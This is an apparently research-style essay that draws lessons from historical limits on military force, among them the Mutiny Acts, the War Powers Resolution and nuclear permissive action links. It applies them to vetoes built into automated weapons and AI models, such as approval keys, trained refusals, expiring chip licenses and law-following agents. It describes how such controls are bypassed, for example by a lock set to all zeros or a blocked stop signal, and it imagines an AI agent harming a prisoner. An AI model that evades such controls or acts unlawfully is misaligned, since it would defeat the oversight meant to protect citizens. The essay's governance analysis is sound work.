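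England's peace with France in 1697 tested the arrangement. William expected another war and wanted to keep a large army, but Parliament cut the army in England to 7,000 men and made him send his Dutch guards home. It also let the Mutiny Act lapse in 1698 and didn't pass another for more than three years. The remaining soldiers did not all desert, so the lapse alone didn't abolish the army. Parliament's control of pay probably mattered more. William could not keep the army he wanted, and he did not try to do so by force.

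Victorian governments still followed the same practice. The *Mutiny Act 1874* (vLex) opens with nearly the same words about a standing army and sets its size at 128,994 men. *Armed Forces to continue to exist*, a 2010 post by the legal blogger ObiterJ, describes a draft order that would extend the armed forces' legal basis until November 2011. Ministers usually renew that basis by order each year, and Parliament must renew the underlying authority every five years, according to Forces News.

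The limit has survived for more than three centuries, but it now restrains the prime minister rather than the monarch. William III did not control the House of Commons, but a modern prime minister directs the armed forces and usually leads the majority that votes on renewal, so renewal has become routine. The old dispute between king and Parliament is little help in predicting what would happen if a prime minister with a loyal majority wanted to misuse the army.

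### The sixty-day clock

Congress tried something similar in 1973, when it passed the War Powers Resolution over President Nixon's veto. A president who sends forces into hostilities, or where hostilities are clearly about to begin, must report to Congress within 48 hours. Unless Congress authorises the operation, he must end it within 60 days of the report, or up to 90 if the troops need longer to withdraw safely. On paper, a president who wants a long war needs Congress to act, just as William needed Parliament.

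But nothing happens automatically on the sixty-first day. Soldiers still draw their pay, and officers can still punish them for disobeying. The president's own lawyers also decide, at least at first, whether the sixty days have begun. According to *Trump Must Justify Iran War to Congress Now*, from the watchdog group POGO, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel accepted in 1980 that Congress could impose the deadline. Since then, presidents have mostly argued that it didn't apply to what they were doing. *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days* (Anderson 2026) describes several of their arguments, and the second Trump administration has added others.

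| Operation | Why the administration thought the deadline did not apply |
|---|---|
| Libya, 2011 | Limited, low-risk air operations were not "hostilities" |
| Iraq and Syria under Biden | Each round of strikes was separate and started a new clock |
| Defence of shipping under Biden | Forces that only returned fire had not been "introduced" into hostilities |
| Suspected drug boats, 2025 | Drones did most of the firing, and the boats could not endanger Americans |
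| Venezuela, 2026 | The operation to capture President Maduro was too small and brief |
| Iran, May 2026 | A ceasefire had ended the hostilities |

The argument about boats bears most directly on drones. The law's 60-day clock started on September 4, 2025, when the administration told Congress about its first strike. As the 60 days ran out, the head of the Office of Legal Counsel told lawmakers that the law did not restrict the campaign, the Daily Herald reported. In the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements to be regulated*, a senior official argued that even on its broadest reading, the law covered only operations that put American service members in danger, and that these strikes came largely from unmanned aircraft launched from distant ships. If that is what "hostilities" means, replacing pilots with drones reduces what the law covers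 without any amendment.

The operation against Iran was much larger. The United States began bombing on February 28, 2026, and the administration reported to Congress on March 2, so the 60 days ended on May 1. Trump ordered a ceasefire on April 7, and on May 1 he wrote to Congress that hostilities had "terminated", though the navy was blockading Iranian ports and had fired on an Iranian ship on April 19. Three days after the letter, he launched a new operation to protect shipping, and in its first two days Iranian forces reportedly attacked American forces more than ten times.

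Anderson thinks the letter is hard to reconcile with the law, because the law also covers situations where fighting is about to start. A speaker quoted in Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution* added that the Supreme Court treated a blockade as an act of war during the Civil War. *Trump's Interpretation of the War Powers Resolution Is Wrong But Not Crazy*, in the newsletter Executive Functions, is slightly more favorable to the administration. Senators also asked the administration to publish the legal opinion behind its position (Senator Kelly's office, *Letter to OLC*, 2026).

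On June 23, 2026, the Senate voted 50–48 for a resolution, already passed by the House, that directed President Trump to end the war with Iran. *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (Zengerle, 2026) reports that this was the first time both chambers had done so under the War Powers Resolution of 1973. The White House replied that the vote had no legal force. The Supreme Court had greatly weakened such resolutions in 1983, when it ruled that Congress could not bind the executive with measures that never went to the president for signature or veto. If a measure does go to the president, he can veto it, and Congress then needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him.

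Two weeks later, on July 7, the fighting resumed. Trump's new notice to Congress opened another 60-day period, according to The Straits Times' *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed* (2026). But in April the State Department's legal adviser had described the conflict as ongoing since at least June 2025, as POGO's *The War Clock Never Stopped* notes. The administration therefore treated the conflict as new in July after describing it as continuous in April. The House voted again in July to halt the war, but the Senate rejected a similar measure, the Associated Press reported in *House again OKs resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran* (2026). The Senate rejected another by 49–50 on September 24, according to CBS News' *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support*. By then, 60 days had passed since the July notice too.

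*Reasserting Congressional War Powers* (Ruhl, 2026) concludes that presidents have established a new norm under which they can invade a sovereign country without authorisation. Anderson argues that the deadline still has some effect. Presidents adjust the pace and scale of operations to make their legal arguments plausible, partly to avoid a lawsuit they could lose. A missed deadline also gives members of the president's party a respectable reason to oppose him, and Senator Susan Collins changed her vote on those grounds. A long war also needs money from Congress, and the administration was expected to ask for nearly $100 billion.

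Neither chamber had passed a resolution against the war when Anderson wrote this in early May, but both had by late June, so he was right that opposition could grow. The resumption of fighting in July suggests that political opposition was not enough to deter Trump. In the removal model, the deadline raises qL, but by much less than Congress must have hoped in 1973.

### Japan changes the meaning of Article 9

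Article 9 of Japan's 1947 constitution renounces war and the use of force to settle international disputes, and forbids the country to maintain armed forces. In 1954 the government created the Self-Defense Forces anyway, arguing that the constitution allowed the minimum needed to defend the country. For decades, it held that the constitution did not allow collective self-defense, which means fighting to protect an ally when Japan itself is not under attack. Yamamoto (2016), in *Interpretation of the Pacifist Article of the Constitution*, explains that the Bureau of Cabinet Legislation, the government's legal office, developed this reading.

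The pressure for change built up slowly, as China grew stronger and North Korea developed nuclear weapons. Prime Minister Shinzo Abe set up an advisory panel in May 2007 but resigned that year. After returning to power he revived the panel, and in August 2013 he appointed a sympathetic diplomat from outside the bureau to run the bureau. The Advisory Panel on Reconstruction of the Legal Basis for Security (2014) reported in May 2014. On July 1 the cabinet decided that Japan could defend an ally under attack after all, if the attack threatened Japan's survival and Japan used no more force than necessary. Parliament passed laws to put this into effect in September 2015.

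Amending Article 9 would have required two thirds of both houses of parliament and a majority in a referendum. The cabinet could change its interpretation of the article without either. A critic in Asia Research News' *Cabinet Decision Fails as an Interpretation, Gets a Score of 0* objected to bypassing voters in this way. Defenders replied, correctly, that officials had always accepted Japan's right to collective self-defence under international law. But under the old interpretation Japan could not exercise that right, and the change was meant to allow it to.

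The wording helped make the change look small. *Cabinet Decision on Development of Seamless Security Legislation to Ensure Japan's Survival* (Prime Minister of Japan and His Cabinet, 2014) opens with the country's long record of peace. Abe told reporters that the question was not an abstract one about whether the constitution allowed collective self-defence ("The World and Japan" Database, 2014). The Tokyo Foundation notes that the decision's title doesn't mention collective self-defence and its text doesn't highlight it, partly because Abe's coalition partner, New Komeito, was resisting.

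New Komeito's resistance also helped keep the change narrow, and Abe promised to maintain the general rule against sending troops overseas, as Lawfare reported at the time. Article 9 therefore still limits Japanese governments, but how much now depends on what they consider a threat to Japan's survival. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could be such a threat.

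### Costa Rica gets rid of its army

After a six-week civil war in 1948, Costa Rica had both a defeated national army and the volunteer force of José Figueres, who now led the government. According to The Tico Times' *Abolition of the Army in Costa Rica* (2021), keeping an army would have meant choosing one of the two, hoping it stayed loyal, and finding money for its equipment while schools and hospitals were short of funds. On December 1, Figueres announced that there would be no army. Eguizábal's *Why Did Costa Rica Really Abolish Its Military?* attributes the decision to politics rather than pacifism.

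The first test came nine days later, when Figueres's exiled opponents invaded from Nicaragua. Costa Rica fought with volunteers and appealed to the other American states. A treaty it had signed with them in 1947 treated an attack on one as an attack on all, and the Jamaica Observer (2014) gives this as one reason for disbanding the army. In April 1949 the minister of public security seized barracks in the capital in a failed revolt, which probably made the government even more wary of armed forces. On October 31, eleven months after the announcement, a constituent assembly wrote the abolition into the constitution. According to The Tico Times' *Dec 1 1948 Costa Rica's Peaceful Revolution* (2023), the government gave the Bellavista barracks to the national university the same day, to house a museum. Exiles attacked again in 1955, and Costa Rica again survived without restoring its army.

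Article 12 of Costa Rica's constitution abolishes the army "as a permanent institution" but lets the country organise military forces under a continental agreement or for national defence (Future Policy, *Costa Rica's Constitutional Abolition*). A president could use this exception as a pretext to rebuild the army, but recruiting officers, buying weapons and building bases would take years and attract attention. Of these cases, abolition comes closest to a foreclosure guarantee, because after a while the government had no army to use.

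Figueres's sincerity is hard to judge because he gained from the decision. He got rid of a defeated enemy's army and the risk that his own commanders would turn on him. Later presidents have had little reason to reverse it, since an army might overthrow them too, so B in the removal model is low in most years. The treaty and the likelihood that the United States would help lowered B further by making an army less necessary. Even without an army, a determined ruler could still use the police against her opponents.

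### Which limits held

The six cases differ in who benefited from the limit, whether it had an escape clause, what happened if nobody acted, and how easily people could recognise a breach.

| Limit | Who gained from keeping it | Escape clause | If nobody acted | Was a breach plain? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British gold, 1797 | Bondholders | Yes, unwritten | Each temporary suspension expired | Yes | Suspended for 24 years, then restored |
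| Argentine peso, 1991 | Savers and people with dollar debts | No | The fixed rate stayed | Yes | Collapsed in 2001–02 |
| Mutiny Acts, 1689 | Parliament | Not needed, as Parliament could renew | Military discipline lost its legal basis | Yes | Still renewed |
| Costa Rica's army, 1948 | Elected governments | Yes, for defence | There was still no army | Yes | Held |
| Article 9, Japan | Pacifist voters and New Komeito | No | The old reading stayed | Disputed | Reinterpreted in 2014 |
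| War Powers Resolution, 1973 | Congress | Only 30 extra days | The operation continued | Disputed | Repeatedly evaded |

Whether a limit survived seems to have depended most on whether the people who gained from it could also defend it. Parliament could refuse to pay William's soldiers, and Costa Rica's presidents only had to refrain from building an army. Members of Congress have similar power over money, but many belong to the president's party and lose something by opposing him. Argentine savers wanted the fixed exchange rate to survive, but they could not supply the dollars it needed, and they worsened the shortage by withdrawing their own.

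Governments in Japan and the United States kept the text of their limits but changed its meaning. A government couldn't do that to a fixed exchange rate without people noticing when they changed money at the bank. But a limit can fail even when everyone can see the breach, as Argentina's fixed rate did.

The rule about inaction helps only if something stops when time runs out. Officers lost a power they needed when a Mutiny Act expired, but a president whose 60 days run out loses only a legal argument, which his lawyers can replace. Under a similar rule for the drone lock, the drones would have to stop working unless there was a renewal.

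Escape clauses have a mixed record. Britain's worked because the emergency was obvious and lenders knew what the government had to restore afterwards. Bjørnskov and Voigt's results suggest that many governments take advantage of looser clauses. Argentina shows the danger of having no escape clause, though a country with such a poor record might have gained little from one, since nobody trusted it to use the clause honestly.

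Six cases can't establish how much each condition matters. Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways, so the cases leave out at least ten combinations. The cases are also famous and their outcomes are known, which makes it easy to judge in hindsight that a breach was "plain" or that the right people had an interest in the limit. Two concern money, where a government can restore a broken promise years later, but deaths caused by an unlocked drone can't be undone. The cases are more useful for ruling out simple claims. Britain and Costa Rica show that a limit can survive with an escape clause, and the War Powers Resolution shows that a deadline can pass without stopping anything.

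## Nuclear weapon locks since 1962

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right numbers. Government lawyers can't get around it by reinterpreting it, as they did with Article 9 and the War Powers Resolution. The United States has used PALs since the early 1960s, which gives them the longest public record of any technical limit on force.

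*US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* (Elliott 2005) distinguishes safety features, which prevent disasters in fires and crashes, from control features, which prevent deliberate misuse. A permissive action link (PAL) is a control feature. Early models took three or four digits, and some were ordinary mechanical combination locks. Later ones take up to 12 digits, sit deep inside the warhead and disable it after too many wrong codes.

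Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who spent decades studying nuclear command, explained in a comment published by Arms Control Wonk (2008) that military commands, not the president, hold the codes that unlock the weapons. Many commanders have copies, so that an attack on Washington would not leave every weapon locked. The codes the president carries serve to prove his identity.

### Kennedy's order

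Late in 1960, members of Congress toured American nuclear weapons in Europe with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. At a German airfield they found a plane ready to take off, carrying live nuclear weapons, with a German pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. He said he would shoot the pilot if the pilot tried to leave without permission. Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead. Elliott notes that the United States first wanted permissive action links (PALs) to protect against its allies rather than its enemies.

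In May 1962 President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four dangers that a lock might address. His memo appears with Kennedy's decision in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962).

| Danger | Wiesner's view of the locks available in 1962 |
|---|---|
| One deranged person sets off a weapon | Other measures partly prevented this, and locks would probably settle it |
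| The United States fails to meet legal and political requirements for control of its weapons | Outside his technical review |
| American or allied troops use a weapon without permission in a crisis or a battle | Locks would deter them |
| An organized group or a foreign power seizes a weapon and uses it | Locks could not fully prevent this until engineers found a way to make a weapon destroy itself |

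The president's own misuse of a weapon was not on the list.

Wiesner estimated the cost of five programs. The cheapest, at about $3 million, covered the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and the bombs on allied aircraft kept on alert. Kennedy chose the broadest, at about $23 million. In National Security Action Memorandum 160, dated June 6, 1962, he ordered locks for all nuclear weapons that the United States had sent or would send to NATO commands, for both American and allied forces. The program included weapons in Britain and on aircraft carriers in European waters, but not the missiles and bombers based in the United States.

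The armed forces resisted PALs for years because a unit under attack might never receive the code, and a faulty lock would leave it with a useless weapon. Wiesner thought the equipment was too simple to make the weapons less reliable. Any level of command could hold the codes, even the American officer who guarded the weapon. If an emergency required it, he wrote, releasing the code to that officer would "revert to the state of readiness and control that exists today".

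The lock's strength therefore depended on who held the code. If a distant headquarters held it, a unit in Germany could not use the weapon alone, but the lock added little to an armed guard who carried the code himself. The armed forces eventually accepted PALs, partly because the locks gave them more freedom. In a tense period, a commander could spread locked weapons over many sites, making them harder for an enemy to destroy, and still keep control of them.

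During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Jupiter missiles in Turkey still had no PALs, so Kennedy relied on a cruder method. On his orders, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's explicit permission.

Wiesner had expected engineers to finish the work by August 1964. In March 1963, the US National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) put the program ahead of almost everything else. But when Greece and Turkey came close to war over Cyprus in 1974, the US defense secretary learned that many tactical (short-range) nuclear weapons still had no PAL, and that some commanders in the two countries wanted to get hold of the weapons. Engineers needed another two years to fit the rest. As late as 1981, about half of the American nuclear weapons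 in Europe had only mechanical locks.

The navy kept PALs off its weapons at sea, where no ally had custody of them and a code might not reach a submarine. It relied on procedures that involved most of the crew, and added a coded control to its missile submarines only in the late 1990s.

### Eight zeros

Kennedy's order did not cover the Minuteman, a long-range missile kept in silos in the United States. In the US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), officials put off a decision on locks for the missile until they had a feasibility report.

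Robert McNamara, who had been defense secretary at the time, told Blair in January 2004 that he had personally made sure the Minuteman force got its locks, which he considered essential. Blair answered that the crews had all known the combination. "I am shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged," McNamara said, and asked who had authorized it.

Blair (2004), in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, blamed Strategic Air Command (SAC), the part of the air force that ran the missiles. By his account, SAC worried less about unauthorized launches than about locks delaying authorized ones, so it quietly set the code to eight zeros. When Blair served on a launch crew in the early 1970s, his checklist included a step to confirm that nobody had dialed in any digit other than zero.

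The story spread widely in 2013, and the House Armed Services Committee asked the air force whether it was true. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports the answer that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable a MM ICBM" (a Minuteman missile). Blair quotes the same sentence with "enable or launch" instead of "enable". Enabling a Minuteman makes it ready to accept a launch command. Crews then have to turn their keys, and a launch normally takes commands from two separate control centers, so neither side was suggesting that one officer could have started a war alone.

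In his reply, Blair (2015) relied on three documents:

- The technical manual in force in 1973 put the eight dials on the enabling panel at 00000000 "under normal conditions". The launch checklist had a step for turning the enabling switch but none for entering a code.
- The manual of March 1978 had a new step, in which a crew member entered an unlock code before turning the switch.
- SAC's official history for 1977 described a plan to end the control centers' "independent launch capability" by taking the enabling code out of them. From then on, the code would arrive with the order to launch.

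Taken literally, the air force's sentence means only that no one used eight zeros as a code to enable a missile. The air force didn't deny that the dials were set to zero, or that before 1977 a crew could enable its missiles without receiving anything from outside. The second point matters much more for control. The air force also told Congress that launching requires codes that the control centers don't store, as Commonplace Facts (2020) reports. But that statement is in the present tense, and Blair agrees that the system has worked this way since 1977. He objected that the air force had left out the change.

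Both sides may have been right about the zeros. According to the 1973 manual, turning the switch made a "secure code" available to the next panel, and according to SAC's history, there was an enabling code inside the control center. The equipment may have stored the real code, in which case the zeros were just the required dial setting. Blair would then have been wrong that eight zeros were the unlock code, though the crews would still have had everything they needed, as he claimed.

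Blair's evidence has some gaps. The manual gives the position of the dials in normal conditions, so he relies on crew members' memories and the missing checklist step to establish what would have happened in a war. He wasn't on a crew in the 1960s, and his evidence for those years is that the older manuals don't mention unlock codes. Elliott adds that the Minuteman device may not have been a PAL in the strict sense, since no known PAL takes eight digits. McNamara may also have misremembered what he had ordered, given the 1963 memo. But SAC's own historians described the change in 1978, long before the dispute began, and the air force's sentence doesn't contradict them.

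SAC seems to have made the change mainly to save money. It wanted fewer crews, which meant more shifts for each officer, so it decided to let one of the two people on duty sleep. This conflicted with the two-person rule, which requires two qualified people to watch each other whenever they are near nuclear weapons or the controls. SAC therefore needed a technical replacement for the sleeping officer. Blair had been urging the air force since 1974 to activate the locks as a defense against terrorists, but he attributes the change to the cost cutting.

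If Blair is right, the people who maintained the Minuteman panels made the lock useless without removing it, and a defense secretary who wanted it to work still believed it did. An inspector who checked only that every control center had a panel would have found nothing wrong. Inspectors of the drone lock would likewise need to know how the president's engineers had configured it, because the software could prompt for the judge's key but accept any number. SAC had to hide what it was doing from its superiors, whereas engineers who weakened the drone lock for the president would have their superior's help.

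### Whom the locks restrain

Permissive action links (PALs) stop officers, allies and thieves from using a nuclear weapon against the president's wishes, but they do not stop the president from using one.

To order a strike, the president reads a response from a card, known as the biscuit, to a duty officer in the Pentagon's command center. *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) describes the next steps. The command center sends the order directly to the crews, with a code that unlocks the missiles for the strike the president has chosen. The crews check the order against codes in their safes. They then need two to seven minutes to fire a land-based missile, or 15 to 20 minutes to fire one from a submarine.

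The president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's agreement. Wellerstein (2017), in *The President and the Bomb, Part III*, found air force doctrine from 2015 in which the order goes from the president through the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to the commanders, without passing through the defense secretary. Some writers had thought that the secretary had to confirm the order, because a directive from the 1970s placed the secretary in the chain of command. William Perry, a former defense secretary, said that the secretary's objection would have no legal or practical effect. At a hearing of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2017), the committee's chairman said that the president had this authority whether or not an enemy had attacked, and that nobody could revoke an order once it was given and verified.

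Everyone who handles the weapons works under the two-person rule, and the military regularly checks their mental fitness. Wellerstein notes that the president faces no similar checks. In the early 1970s Major Harold Hering, training as a launch officer, asked how he could know that an order from the president was lawful and sane. He kept asking because the answers didn't satisfy him, and the air force removed him from the service.

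Officers could still refuse a launch order, as some refused orders in Seoul in 2024. But General Kwak could talk to the commander at the scene and knew whom his soldiers would hurt, while a missile crew has only a few minutes and a coded message to go on. Perry thought the chairman of the Joint Chiefs might try to disobey, at the risk of a court-martial. Wellerstein expects the military to find some way around an obviously deranged order, but not a rash one that arrives in the correct form. He adds that hoping the system will fail at a convenient moment isn't a real check on the president.

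The hardware would allow a stronger check. Blair's 2008 comment describes the president's codes as neither necessary nor sufficient to unlock the missiles. If all the commanders withheld the unlock codes, the president could not launch anything. The commanders can physically veto a launch, but they are ordered and trained not to.

The main argument for sole authority is speed. If enemy missiles are coming, the president may have only minutes to respond, and a second official could be dead or out of reach. General Lee Butler, who commanded the strategic forces at the end of the Cold War, thought planners had taken this much too far. Blair (2014) quotes him as saying they built a system that "powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch". Speed is a weaker argument when no attack is under way, and Jacobson (2018), in *Q&A*, describes Blair as a key figure in the effort to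 add checks on a first strike. Blair's approach resembles the cap on the drones, which left the president free to act alone only in defense.

Even the restraint on subordinates can disappear early in a war. A president who orders a limited strike may also release a universal unlock code in case he dies or loses contact. This code lets crews fire all their missiles. He can lift the limit in minutes, but Blair, Philippe and Weiner point out that locking the weapons again requires new codes, which someone has to carry to each base and submarine. This often takes a full day at a missile base, and some submarines need days or weeks to return to port.

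### Two keys in Britain

Around 1960, Britain had missiles that neither it nor the United States was supposed to be able to fire alone. Under an agreement signed on February 22, 1958, the United States supplied the Royal Air Force (RAF) with 60 Thor missiles, which could reach the Soviet Union. Launching them was to be "a matter for joint decision by the two governments".

Twigge and Scott (2000), in *The Other Other Missiles of October*, explain how the British and American governments shared control of the nuclear missiles. RAF crews operated the missiles, and American officers had custody of the warheads. Each government sent orders through its own channel. A British officer's key started the launch sequence and an American officer's key armed the warhead, so either government could prevent a nuclear launch by withholding its key.

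The British government wanted this partly for appearances. The Labour opposition was asking how much control Britain had over American nuclear operations on its soil. During the negotiations, ministers requested a paragraph on missiles at American bases that "would at least appear to give the UK some physical control".

In practice, the British veto was probably the stronger one, because the RAF crew did nearly all the work of a launch and only one American took part. No Thor ever had a PAL. Twigge and Scott consider it just possible that a British crew could have armed a missile without permission in a crisis, but almost inconceivable that the Americans could have launched one without the British. In 1960 an equipment fault allowed an RAF officer to arm a missile by accident, and the manufacturer and the US Air Force then corrected the fault in all the missiles.

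The American veto had also become weaker. Planners first intended to store the warheads away from the missiles, so preparing for a launch would have taken 24 to 57 hours. With the warheads attached, a missile could be ready in 15 minutes. British intelligence expected no more than 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, and in May 1960 officials decided to attach the warheads. An adviser told the US secretary of state, Christian Herter, that a firing key was now the only real American control, and that an ally with the other key could claim custody just as well. Officials had given up the delay for the sake of readiness, which was also why SAC had neglected its locks.

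Still, the dual-key system restrained each government in a way that a PAL does not restrain a president. Washington could not dismiss the RAF officer who held the British key, and anyone rebuilding the controls to work without that key would have had to do it at a site full of RAF personnel. The judge in the drone example has a key but no control over the site. Britain's veto covered only 60 missiles, though, and the American president could still order a nuclear attack with other weapons. A judge's key would be similarly limited if the president had a second fleet of drones that did not require it. The last Thors left service in August 1963.

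### Soviet warheads in Ukraine

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory. Budjeryn (2022), in *Non-Proliferation and State Succession*, counts 176 long-range missiles with 1,240 warheads, 44 bombers with about 600 nuclear cruise missiles, and some 2,600 tactical weapons. Soviet engineers had built the launch system as a single network with cables leading to Moscow, and the new states agreed to keep it under unified control. Russia, not Ukraine, therefore had the means to launch these weapons.

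President Leonid Kravchuk wanted to be able to stop a launch from Ukrainian soil. He asked his specialists for a "blocking button", but they found they couldn't build one. Instead he shared a spoken code with General Volodymyr Mikhtyuk, who commanded the missile army in Ukraine and was not supposed to carry out a launch order from Moscow without the code.

Budjeryn argues in *The Disintegration of the USSR and the Fate of the Soviet Nuclear* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025) that this veto rested entirely on Mikhtyuk's loyalty. Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who took part in the negotiations, recalls that Ukrainian officials seemed confident that no missile would be launched without Kravchuk's order. No crisis ever tested the arrangement. Kravchuk had to rely on one officer's willingness to refuse because he had failed to get a technical limit.

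Ukrainian personnel guarded the weapons, which also weakened Russia's control over them. By 1992 Ukraine's armed forces had taken over even the central warhead stores. Estimates differed on how long the codes would have kept Ukraine from using the weapons. *Time* reported that senior Russian officers believed Ukraine was doing all it could to break the codes, especially those on cruise missiles and bombs, and would need six months to a year. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's nukeless fate* (2023) cites Western analysts who thought Ukraine could gain complete operational control in 12 to 18 months.

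Neither estimate is reliable. Russian officers had an interest in alarming Western governments, which were pressing Ukraine to disarm. The Euromaidan Press article aims to rebut the common view that the weapons were useless to Ukraine. Experts also disagree about whether Ukraine tried to gain operational control. Robin Möser, a contributor to the 2025 forum, says it never did, while Polina Sinovets, another contributor, thinks Kravchuk was interested in creating a Ukrainian deterrent.

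If the estimates were roughly right, a lock whose code someone else holds can delay a skilled owner by six to 18 months. Ukraine was skilled, since its factories had produced 70% of the Soviet Union's land-based strategic missiles. Such a delay would outlast many crises. For the drone lock to cause a similar delay, someone outside the president's command would have to build it and keep its secrets.

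Russia moved the tactical nuclear weapons in Ukraine to its own territory rather than trust locks. Its officials could not be sure that all the weapons had permissive action links (PALs). The general who ran Russia's warhead directorate from 1992 later wrote that even Russia's own forces weren't fully equipped with them until 1993. Ukraine's President Kravchuk suspended the transfer in February 1992, but his defense ministry, still under strong Russian influence, resumed it without civilian approval and completed it by May.

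Ukraine would have needed more than codes to keep the remaining weapons. It couldn't enrich uranium or extract plutonium, so it had no way to replace the warheads as they aged. The United States and Russia pressed it to give them up. It sent the last warheads to Russia by June 1996, in exchange for reactor fuel, American money for dismantling the missiles and bombers, and security assurances from Russia, Britain and the United States in the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994.

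Ukraine was in much the same position as the opposition movement that disarms in the drone example. The memorandum specified no consequences for a government that broke it. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Pifer thinks Ukraine might have chosen differently if its leaders had seriously expected an invasion, but Budjeryn found no widespread fear of a major Russian war in Kyiv in the early 1990s.

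## Vetoes built into automated weapons and AI models

The locks on American nuclear weapons restrain everyone except the president. Designers of an automated force could restrain her too, because her orders would have to pass through software, and engineers can make that software wait for someone else's consent before acting. They could build such a veto into at least four places.

| Where the veto sits | What triggers it | Who must consent | What happens without consent | Who must cooperate to remove it |
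|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weapon's control software | An order of a listed kind, such as a strike on home soil | The officials on the list, such as the judge | The order never reaches the weapon | The engineers who maintain the software and whoever approves updates |
| The AI model | A request that the model classifies as forbidden | Nobody, unless the rule allows exceptions | The model declines to help | Someone with the weights and staff who can retrain the model |
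| The chips that run the model | A computation outside the chip's rules, or an expired license | Whoever signs the rules or the license | The chip stops, or runs only basic tasks | The signers, or a maker of replacement chips |
| A service that someone else hosts | A request that breaks the host's terms, or any request once the host withdraws | The host | The host's servers return no answer | The host, or a new supplier |

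### Approval steps in the control software

The judge's key is a veto of the first kind. Forethought suggests two ways to share control over fully autonomous weapons so that nobody can use enough of them for a coup. One is to keep the ordinary chain of command, with junior officers each commanding a small group of weapons, so that a general who wants a large force has to go through them. The other is to let a large group of weapons act together but require several people to approve its orders. Bigger changes of objective would need more approvals, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders.

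The number of people a president has to win over could differ a lot between a chain of command and a committee. Suppose 50 officers each command 20 drones. A president who wants 400 drones over the capital needs 20 of those officers to agree. If a committee of five controls the whole fleet by majority vote, she needs three people. The chain of command is also slower and harder to coordinate, which gives armed forces a reason to prefer the committee.

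More tentatively, Forethought suggests a hard rule that AI weapons never fire on a country's own citizens. They could still fight foreign invaders or hostile AI systems inside its borders, but only human soldiers would deal with an uprising. Forethought warns that both this rule and a rule that weapons obey the law could have dangerous edge cases, and wants many independent teams to look for them before anyone deploys the weapons. One obvious case is a president declaring that protesters are foreign agents. A ban on all strikes inside the country would be easier to apply, because a drone can determine its location more easily than it can identify people, but it would also block strikes on invaders.

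Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", a related idea that Eric Drexler proposed in 1987. These are weapons with built-in constraints that limit or prevent their use in attack, for example by letting them fire only in response to aggression. The main difficulty is defining "aggression" in terms of signals that a machine can detect. Patell and Guest think such a weapon could be useful even without a full guarantee, if it were likely to succeed in defense and fail in a first strike.

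Forethought also recommends a remote off-switch under human control, which engineers would program directly instead of relying on what a neural network has learned. But if nobody acts, a drone with an off-switch keeps flying, whereas a drone that needs approval stays on the ground. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, also point out that the owner of a device controls what information reaches it and so can block a stop signal. They conclude that the only reliable remote off-switch is a license that expires unless someone renews it, as the Mutiny Acts did.

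### Refusals trained into the model

Control software can check whether the judge has entered a key but can't tell whether an order is lawful, which an AI model might be able to do. Developers write a document, often called a model spec, that describes how a model should behave, and train the model to follow it. Forethought wants these documents to require models to obey the law and to refuse to help with coups.

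*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest legal case for AI agents that refuse illegal orders. It deals with agents that can do anything on a computer as well as a human expert, and argues that they should be loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law. It calls agents without this limit "AI henchmen" and argues that the law should keep them out of sensitive government roles.

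Earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few legal rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this translation is no longer necessary because AI models can read statutes and case law directly. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, note that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored no higher than a B on law school exams in 2022, while its o3 model earned several A+ grades in 2025.

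*Law-Following AI* argues that lawsuits and prosecutions are not enough to keep government AI agents within the law. It gives the example of a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden under a federal civil rights statute, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI agent runs the prison and does the same thing, the statute doesn't apply, because the agent is not a "person", and the state may be immune. The threat of prison doesn't deter the agent either. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want the government to test agents before deploying them and reject any that score too low. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) stresses that the agents must obey the law even when someone instructs them not to.

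*Law-Following AI* leaves much open, including which laws an agent should follow and how strictly. The hardest question for a limit on rulers is who decides what the law means. An agent that interpreted the law itself might act on eccentric conclusions. It could instead predict what a court would decide, but many rules that bind the executive branch never come before a court. The American president has authority to interpret the law for the executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether a statute could require AI agents to reject the president's interpretation.

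An AI agent's veto would be weak in the cases where it mattered if the agent couldn't reject the government's legal opinions. In 2025, government lawyers decided that drone strikes on suspected drug boats fell outside the War Powers Resolution. An agent trained to accept such opinions would have accepted that one, and it would also accept an opinion that the judge's key was unnecessary.

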